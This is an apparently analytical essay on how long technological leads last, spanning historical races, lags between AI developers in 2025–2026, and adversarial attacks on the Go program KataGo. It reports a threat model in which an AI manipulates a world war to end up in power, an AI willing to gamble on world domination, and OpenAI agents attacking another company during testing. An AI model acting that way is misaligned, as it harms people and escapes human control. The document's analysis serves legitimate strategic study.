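To dominate the world, American leaders would also have had to want it enough to start another world war. In 1946 they proposed placing atomic technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Larks argues in the same discussion that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction, but that an AI might accept it if it wasn't averse to risk and had no moral rules against such an attack. KatjaGrace adds that even if the country could have dominated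 the world, any small group involved would have struggled to do so. For example, the scientists who built the bomb didn't control the aircraft that carried it.

### Battleships, bombs and satellites

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. It also made the rest of the British fleet look out of date. Britain had far more old battleships than Germany, so the new design gave Germany a chance to compete from a more equal start.

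Germany's first battleship of the new type, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after the Dreadnought. It still had the older kind of steam engine, and Germany didn't have a battleship with turbines until 1912. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that the larger ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. American designers had been working on a similar ship before anyone had seen the Dreadnought, so Britain would soon have faced rivals even if it had kept its plans secret.

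Britain nevertheless won the race. It had more shipyards and spent more on its navy, while Germany also had to pay for a large army. When war began in 1914, Britain had roughly three of the new battleships for every two of Germany's. It had kept its lead in numbers even after its three-year lead in design ended.

Bostrom's book includes a table of lags in technologies such as nuclear weapons, satellites and long-range missiles. As KatjaGrace summarizes it, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of those following them. The dates below cover four technologies of this kind and add the third country to succeed:

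| Technology | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, 4 years later | Britain, 7 years after the first |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, 3 years later | Britain, 5 years after the first |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, 4 months later | France, 8 years after the first |
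| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, 10 months later | China, 42 years after the first |

The second country was never more than about four years behind, but it was always a superpower already working on the same problem. The third column is closer to a newcomer's experience, and the waits are much longer. They partly reflect a lack of interest, since most countries never tried to put a person in orbit.

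The lag also depends on what counts as the same achievement. In August 1953, nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Its design was much harder to make more powerful than the American two-stage design, which the Soviet Union did not test until 1955. If the 1953 test counts, the lag was nine months instead of three years.

### One company's lead in chip-making

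Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon, in a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength lets them print very small features. Manufacturers began using these machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, for mass production around 2019, and by the end of 2025 no other company had sold one.

ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, had also worked on extreme ultraviolet lithography, but they gave up because it was extremely expensive and nobody knew whether it would succeed. The light source has to hit tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin with a laser every second. Almost every material absorbs the light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades making all this reliable enough for a factory.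 A new competitor would have to repeat much of that work, find suppliers that could make the parts, and persuade one of very few possible customers to risk a factory on an untested machine.

ASML is one of the best recent examples of a lasting lead, but it was once a follower. It started in 1984 and overtook Nikon and Canon around 2000. American national laboratories did much of the early research on extreme ultraviolet light but had no machine of their own to sell. A strong lead in one generation of the technology therefore didn't guarantee a lead in the next.

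ASML's position gives it little power over governments. It depends on other companies for parts and on a few chip manufacturers for most of its sales. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. ASML may be close to a decisive economic advantage within its own market, but it has nothing like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

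### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. JoshuaFox cites the two conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, because a few hundred men with better technology defeated empires of millions. He argues it can't have been a fluke, since it happened twice.

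Other readers of KatjaGrace's guide object that the Spaniards had a lot of help. Diseases from Europe killed huge numbers of people, including many leaders. Local enemies of the empires joined the invaders, expecting to be better off afterwards. At the final siege of the Aztec capital, fewer than 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of local allies. JoshuaFox writes that the Spaniards had no reinforcements from the Old World, but this is wrong in Cortés's case, since several ships brought him more men and he won over most of a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

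Daniel Kokotajlo replied that local allies don't invalidate the comparison, because an AI trying to take over would have allies too. He imagines a world war between human factions in which an AI advises one side or manipulates events behind the scenes, and is somehow in charge when the war ends. On this view, the Spaniards' most important achievement was ending up as rulers of the people who had fought for them.

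The Spaniards' alliances with local factions are a good answer to the claim that a small group can win only if it does the fighting itself. But because guns, steel and horses alone didn't defeat the empires, the conquests provide little evidence about how large a technological lead has to be. They suggest that a moderate lead can be enough when the other side is divided and its factions don't realize what their ally intends. Inca forces learned to use captured horses and weapons within a few years, but by then the Spaniards already held the capital.

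Other Spanish expeditions had similar weapons and failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom only four survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Anyone who looks only at Cortés and Pizarro will overestimate how often a few hundred well-armed men could conquer a country.

Mateusz similarly points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the political results it wanted. He also cites the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off outsiders with simple weapons. This example is weaker, as he partly admits, because outsiders have little to gain from the island. A modern state could occupy it if it didn't care how many islanders died. He argues that racing for superior AI makes sense only if the winner can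 impose its will without causing morally unacceptable harm, and that this takes a much larger advantage than winning a battle does.

### When complexity protects the leader

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that complexity has hindered competition in military technology, although people in this debate usually cite complexity as a reason to expect competition. Their article *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) challenges the common belief that rising powers can save time and money by copying others' inventions, and that global trade and computer espionage have made this easier than ever.

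Gilli and Gilli begin with the growing number of parts in a combat aircraft, from hundreds in the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part has to work with others. There are about 45,000 possible pairs among 300 parts and 45 billion among 300,000. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. A small change in one part can cause heat, vibration or interference somewhere else.

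They then argue that the growth in complexity has changed the kind of knowledge an imitator needs. A design can list every part of an engine without showing why earlier versions failed, or how hot a blade can get before it cracks. Engineers learn these things through years of testing, and much of what they learn is never written down, so a spy can steal the drawings and still miss most of the knowledge. That knowledge is also spread across large organisations, so no single employee can take it all to a rival.

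A country needs its own laboratories, test facilities and experienced engineers to use the technology it steals. Economists call this absorptive capacity. Gilli and Gilli argue that this capacity has become more specialized, so a country with excellent car and electronics industries may still be unable to build a good fighter engine. A follower therefore has to repeat much of the leader's work before it can copy the leader's results.

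Imperial Germany caught up with Britain less than three years after the Dreadnought, although it couldn't use cyber espionage and had much less experience of building large warships. China struggled for much longer to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite having access to world markets and conducting extensive espionage. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017. The early J-20s also relied on Russian engines, because China couldn't yet make a suitable one.

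If Gilli and Gilli are right, a follower could still be behind after ten years because of the same difficulties that stop a leader from getting far ahead in a month.

Two cases can't establish a trend over a century, and these differ in more than complexity. Germany was one of the world's richest industrial powers when it built the Nassau, while China was still fairly poor when it began work on the J-20. That difference may explain part of the longer delay. Aircraft engines are also an unusually difficult technology, and China has caught up much faster in others, such as drones and some kinds of missile.

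A follower may not need to copy the leader's best weapon. China has built missiles that threaten American aircraft carriers and air bases, which could reduce the value of the F-22 without matching it in the air. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who answered Gilli and Gilli in the same journal, had earlier proposed a broader explanation of how military innovations spread. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that their spread depends on how much they cost and how much an armed force must reorganize to use them. On that account, a complex technology can spread quickly if it is cheap and fits easily into existing organizations.

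The F-22's lead also mattered less over time because the United States stopped building the plane in 2011, with fewer than 200 in service. China fielded its own stealth fighter, the J-20, twelve years after the F-22 and kept building it. By the mid-2020s, outside estimates put the number of J-20s above the number of F-22s.

Like the F-22, a leading AI model takes a large organisation with a lot of unwritten experience to build, so Gilli and Gilli's argument applies well to the ability to produce the next one. But the trained model is a file, and a thief with suitable chips could run a copy immediately without knowing why it worked. Larks argues in KatjaGrace's discussion that a country leaving a shared nuclear project would still have to build reactors and get nuclear material, while one leaving a shared AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. Stealing a model would close the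 capability gap for a while. If the leader then improved its model and the thief couldn't, the gap would open again, unless the stolen model was good enough to do the research.

### What these cases can't settle

Averaging these leads would not give a reliable forecast, because the examples are the ones people remember. People remember the atomic bomb and the Dreadnought because the races were dramatic, and the Spanish conquests because the invaders won. A list like this may leave out a company that has kept a useful manufacturing method secret for 50 years, and it will leave out most of the inventors who came second and gave up.

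Some patterns still seem fairly robust. A determined rival with comparable industry has usually produced a first working version within about five years. Countries without that industry have taken much longer or never tried. Leads have lasted a decade or more, even against well-funded rivals, where the technology needed unusual suppliers and long experience, as with lithography and stealth fighters. Established AI developers therefore have better prospects of catching up than newcomers. These patterns also suggest that access to the same supply of chips and experienced researchers would help a follower more than a stolen description of the leader's method.

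Christiano argues in KatjaGrace's guide that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through one side in a war, so anyone who expects AI to give a small group lasting power has to explain why AI is unusual. The most obvious difference is that no earlier technology did its own research, though some helped people improve them, as when engineers use machine tools to make better machine tools and computers to design better computers. KatjaGrace also mentions writing, whose inventor might have seen it as a way to speed up all later progress but probably shouldn't have hoarded it to gain power. In all these cases, people still had to do most of the thinking, so a leader couldn't suddenly start working ten times faster.

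In the earlier example, which used Mansfield's averages, the follower was 3.1 years behind because the details took a year to leak and the product took 2.1 years to copy. If AI made both companies' research and copying ten times faster, and the details still took a year to leak, the follower would be only 1.2 years behind. But in that time the leader would do as much research as used to take 12 years, nearly four times as much as it did during the original 3.1-year lead.

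## How far apart AI developers are today, and how followers catch up

Today's leading AI developers are weeks or months apart, compared with about three years in the example that used Mansfield's averages. The best public record of who is ahead is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many different tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best model now scores 174, according to the visualisation group Globaia, which uses Epoch's data.

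### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the longest since GPT-4.

In some of those 17 changes, a developer overtook its own earlier model. Globaia counts 12 changes from one developer to another since GPT-4. Many changes were also too small to be sure of. Between February and April 2026, the highest score rose from 156.6 (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 157.7 (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro) and then 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro), but Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide.

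Epoch AI found that all the models that have led the index since 2023 came from American developers. So the frequent changes at the top are good evidence that a few established companies can keep overtaking each other, but weaker evidence that newcomers could overtake them.

The company xAI is a partial exception. It started in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4, level with the o3 model that OpenAI had released three months earlier. Much of that progress seems to have come from using more compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, Grok 4 took more than seven times as much computing power as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. A newcomer could therefore reach the frontier in about two years if its backers would pay for one of the largest training runs in the world.

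### How many months behind

Epoch also measures how long open-weight models take to catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they resample the test results many times and treat the open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If they required it to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

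For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. That was above GPT-5 from the previous August but below Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 in November. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For Chinese models, it found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The two groups overlap only partly, because OpenAI and Meta have also released open-weight models and some Chinese developers keep their best models closed.

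The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

To compare models, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for examinations. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, choosing the values that best fit all the results:

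odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability score was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. At those scores, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving.

The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied greatly by subject. On three sets of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96% or 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved between 96% and 100%. On a test of translating software into another programming language, which CAISI wrote and kept private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of computer-security puzzles, they scored 32% and 71%. A developer could make these two models look nearly equal by choosing its tests carefully. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

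In July CAISI published an evaluation of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability at the level of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its cyber ability at the level of Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on CAISI's private software test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

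The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, each matched the best closed models from four or five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI warns that this lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the much larger jumps that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

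Later results suggest that matching those jumps will take longer. When the two institutes tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that the best American models ran arbitrary code on the target in about half of 41 software tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

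| Measured by | Published | Models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight | General | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight | General | 4 months (6 by score alone) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
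| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Best open-weight | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The figures come from different tests, so they can't show a trend. CAISI's results suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models has been widening, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis has shown it holding roughly steady, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out. By late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a possible lag of up to nine months.

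The shorter estimates of the gap are probably too low. Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting may have made those models look worse than they are.

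### What a gap of 3% means

Press reports often give figures that sound much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

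A difference of a few per cent in score can correspond to a lag of many months. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored eight points, or 5%, below GPT-5.5 Pro, which is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The percentage also depends on where the scale begins. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same eight points would be a 13% difference.

The percentages also shrink on what Fogelson and colleagues call meek measures, such as competition mathematics tests, where the best models all score close to full marks.

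Rankings have a different problem, because a model can fall several places without getting worse. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American developers had released several better models in between.

### Turning months into points

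Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If we round that to 15 points a year, a lag of four months equals five points. Epoch AI measured a larger gap between open-weight and closed models, of eight points, with a range of seven to 11. Most of the difference arises because the four-month lag is based on a generous test for catching up. A stricter test gives a lag of six months, which equals seven or eight points.

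If progress on the index became four times as fast and the lag stayed the same, each gap would be four times as large:

| Lag | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 60 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 points | 20 points |
| 6½ months | 8 points | 33 points |
| 8 months | 10 points | 40 points |

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 when it came out in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5. Even the shortest lag in the table would leave the follower more than 17 points behind. A gap of 33 points is about the distance from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, which came out three years later. As in Kokotajlo's argument, a fixed lag can hide a growing gap.

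To keep the gap at five points, a follower would have to cut its lag from four months to one. DeepSeek needed nearly two months just for the main training run of its V3 model in 2024. A follower that started a run that long on the day it learned of the leader's method would miss the one-month target.

These figures assume that four times as much research progress would mean four times as many points. The leader might gain fewer points if it were limited by compute. Nobody knows whether a 20-point gap would matter as much at the top of the scale as it does now.

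There has already been one smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Followers kept up fairly well. They had taken more than a year to produce an open-weight model as good as GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a LessWrong analysis using different tests. Since the acceleration, the lag has mostly been well under a year, so catching up must have become faster too.

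That is evidence that spillovers can speed up along with research. But the pace only doubled, and during that time the leaders kept releasing their best models to paying customers every few weeks. A leader whose AI was doing most of its research might stop doing so.

### Four advances that others matched

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) and that performance improved when the model had more time to think. It published few details and hid the full chain of reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked in a similar way. This was four months after the o1 preview and less than seven weeks after the finished version.

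According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, DeepSeek's R1 didn't quite catch up with o1. An improved version from May 2025 scored 142.2 on Epoch's index, about level with o1's 142.7, which suggests a lag of about five months.

How DeepSeek did it is still in dispute. It published a method that trains a model on many mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it when a program can confirm that its answer is right. Other researchers reproduced parts of this, so DeepSeek could have rediscovered the method once it knew that something similar worked. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also used distillation. DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that its training data from the web might contain text written by OpenAI's models.

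Although R1 had a matching score, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, however, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, followers were further behind in 2025 than their scores suggested and have since become more serious competitors.

AlphaFold 3 shows how much publication helps followers. Google DeepMind described the system, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, in *Nature* in May 2024. At first it withheld the code and offered only a website with limits on its use. But the paper explained the method in detail, and anyone could download most of the protein structures needed for training. The Chinese company Baidu had a version by the end of August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released one in September.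 In November, six months after the paper, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, with its training code and a licence that allowed commercial use. DeepMind released its own code for academic use the same month.

The Chai and MIT teams were small compared with DeepMind. They could compete because this kind of model takes far less compute than a leading language model, and because DeepMind had already made most of the difficult choices.

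In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The announcements came two days apart, too little time for either company to have copied the other. They had been working in parallel, with similar kinds of model and probably many of the same published ideas, as in the multiple discoveries that Merton collected. In November DeepSeek released an open-weight model that it said had reached the same level on the same problems. The solutions were public by then, so four months is an uncertain estimate of how far DeepSeek was behind.

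In the last case, knowledge may have passed from outsiders to the leader. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, it was ahead of the leading developer in this small area, and its knowledge reached Claude when its scientists used the AI. A leader with many scientists among its customers might often benefit in this way, if its agreements with them allowed it.

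In all four cases, someone else matched the advance within about six months or already had most of it. But these are well-known examples, and the first three involved tests or methods that everyone could see. If a leader found a way to make training runs 20% cheaper and never mentioned it, it would not appear on a list like this.

### How the knowledge travels

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares followers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to escape the wind. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without that advantage. A lag of 13 to 14 months would be about 17 points on Epoch's index. So following may roughly halve the lag, but on this estimate Chinese developers would be little more than a year behind even without it.

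Distillation gets the most attention because it can be much cheaper than independent research. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, according to The Korea Times. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

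The committee was arguing for restrictions, and its "much of" is hard to test. Distillation also depends on access to the leader's model, which the leader can limit by finding and shutting down suspicious accounts or by hiding the model's reasoning.

Followers can also learn from the leader through shared suppliers, according to both ChinaTalk and the committee. Developers now do much of their training on specially written problems and simulated workplaces, where a model practises a task and receives a reward for success. American companies sell this material to both American and Chinese developers. A follower that buys it learns what the leader considers worth practising and avoids the cost of designing the exercises. These suppliers would be of little help if the leader's own AI began to write the exercises.

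Employees who leave a leading developer take with them knowledge that isn't in papers or model outputs, and they can even create a new leader. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has since overtaken OpenAI on some measures.

Researchers move much less between countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* mentions prominent researchers who went back to China, such as the chief executive of Moonshot AI and the chief AI scientist at Tencent. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

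Researchers also pick up ideas from blog posts and conversations at parties, as ChinaTalk notes. Spies may steal technical secrets or the trained model itself. Theft is the hardest route to forecast, because it might happen once in ten years or might already have happened unnoticed.

Followers also learn from each other. DeepSeek and Z.ai release models that anyone can study, and the lead among Chinese developers has changed several times. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had overtaken it by spring 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better still that June. Both Moonshot and DeepSeek were founded only in 2023. American companies use these models too. The software company Cursor built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder. A newcomer can therefore start a few months behind the frontier without paying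 for a large training run.

### Chips and revenue

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. This gives it a lead of only about six months.

The sizes of training runs help explain it. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored two points lower. Epoch AI estimates that it took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Diminishing returns to training compute account for some of this. Once a leader has shown what works, a follower can also skip many of the experiments that take up so much of the leader's compute.

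If that is right, the difference in compute would matter much more if the leader stopped revealing anything, because the follower would have to run the experiments itself with a sixteenth of the chips. Steady lags since 2023 therefore don't show that compute is unimportant.

American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, are meant to preserve this advantage. Qian considers the supply of advanced chips and memory China's main constraint, and argues that plentiful electricity can't make up for the shortage. Ahmed attributes the possible widening of the gap to nine months partly to these controls and partly to a crackdown on distillation. Some American chips still reach Chinese developers, for example through smuggling. The controls also don't restrict American or British followers, which can buy as many chips as they can afford.

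Revenue is even more unevenly spread. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Moonshot's revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June 2026, according to NDTV. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion in August, over 200 times as much. The leaders can spend that money on the next round of chips, which is the feedback Sytsma models.

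Investors have so far filled part of the funding gap. CAISI reports that Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, but that its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in about six months after it listed its shares in January 2026. A follower can raise money on such a valuation as long as investors expect it to stay close to the leader. If they decided it could no longer catch up, it could lose this funding when it needed it most.

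Followers can also win customers on price. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Winning customers this way helps a follower stay in business, but low prices leave it less to spend on catching up.

### Models that stay inside

A public ranking includes only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial advantage, so the lag it measures may understate the real gap.

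CAISI's results give some idea of the size of this effect. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. A comparison of only the released models would have shown a gap of about 20 points instead of 36. CAISI also switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers, including rivals, had access to less capability than the scores suggest.

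Restricting access in this way leaves the follower with less to copy and gives the leader's chosen partners a head start. The leader also earns less from a model that few people can use.

The gap that matters most for the future is between the systems that developers use in their own research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was for a system of this kind. No public test shows whether DeepSeek or Moonshot has anything similar.

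Pauses in 2026 made it even harder to tell how far apart developers were. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked another company during a test. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused further training and use of its most capable models while it added safeguards, and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

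Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and releases nothing for three months, while a follower keeps improving at 15 points a year. The gap between their public models will shrink by almost four points. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the leader stopped its research and is now only four months ahead, or continued in private and is still seven months ahead. In the second case, the public scores understate its lead.

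The follower may also slow down. ChinaTalk argues that if learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and American developers hold back each new model for six months longer, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap might then stay the same or even grow. Limiting American research itself would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk thinks it probably wouldn't eliminate it, because Chinese developers are short of chips and each further step takes several times as much compute.

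That conclusion matters for policy because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, and none had a clear answer.

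## Experiments on whether a stronger player can be beaten or displaced

The tests behind these rankings give every AI system the same tasks and compare the scores. But in a direct contest, a system with a much lower score may still win if it finds one weakness in its opponent. Games are useful for studying such upsets because researchers can play thousands of them under the same rules. Biologists have used bacteria to study whether one successful type takes over completely or leaves room for others.

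### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines for each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

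In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's reply, but had no access to the network's parameters.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, and its training took 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

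They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a much more effective attacker. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

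Training this attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It loses to human amateurs because it learned to exploit one weakness in KataGo but very little else about Go.

The attacker did much worse against programs it had never practised on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team adapted its strategy more successfully. After studying the attacker's games, he won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

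### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Within months, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for longer against the repaired program, and it recovered much of its success.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. The table combines results from both teams:

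| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest KataGo of 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Strongest KataGo of 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
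| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against attacks the defender had seen but failed against a freshly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands the trick can spot them all, but the programs seem to learn each shape separately.

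The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched for longer. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness. But producing those attacks would take a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers took 18 times as much compute as the defence.

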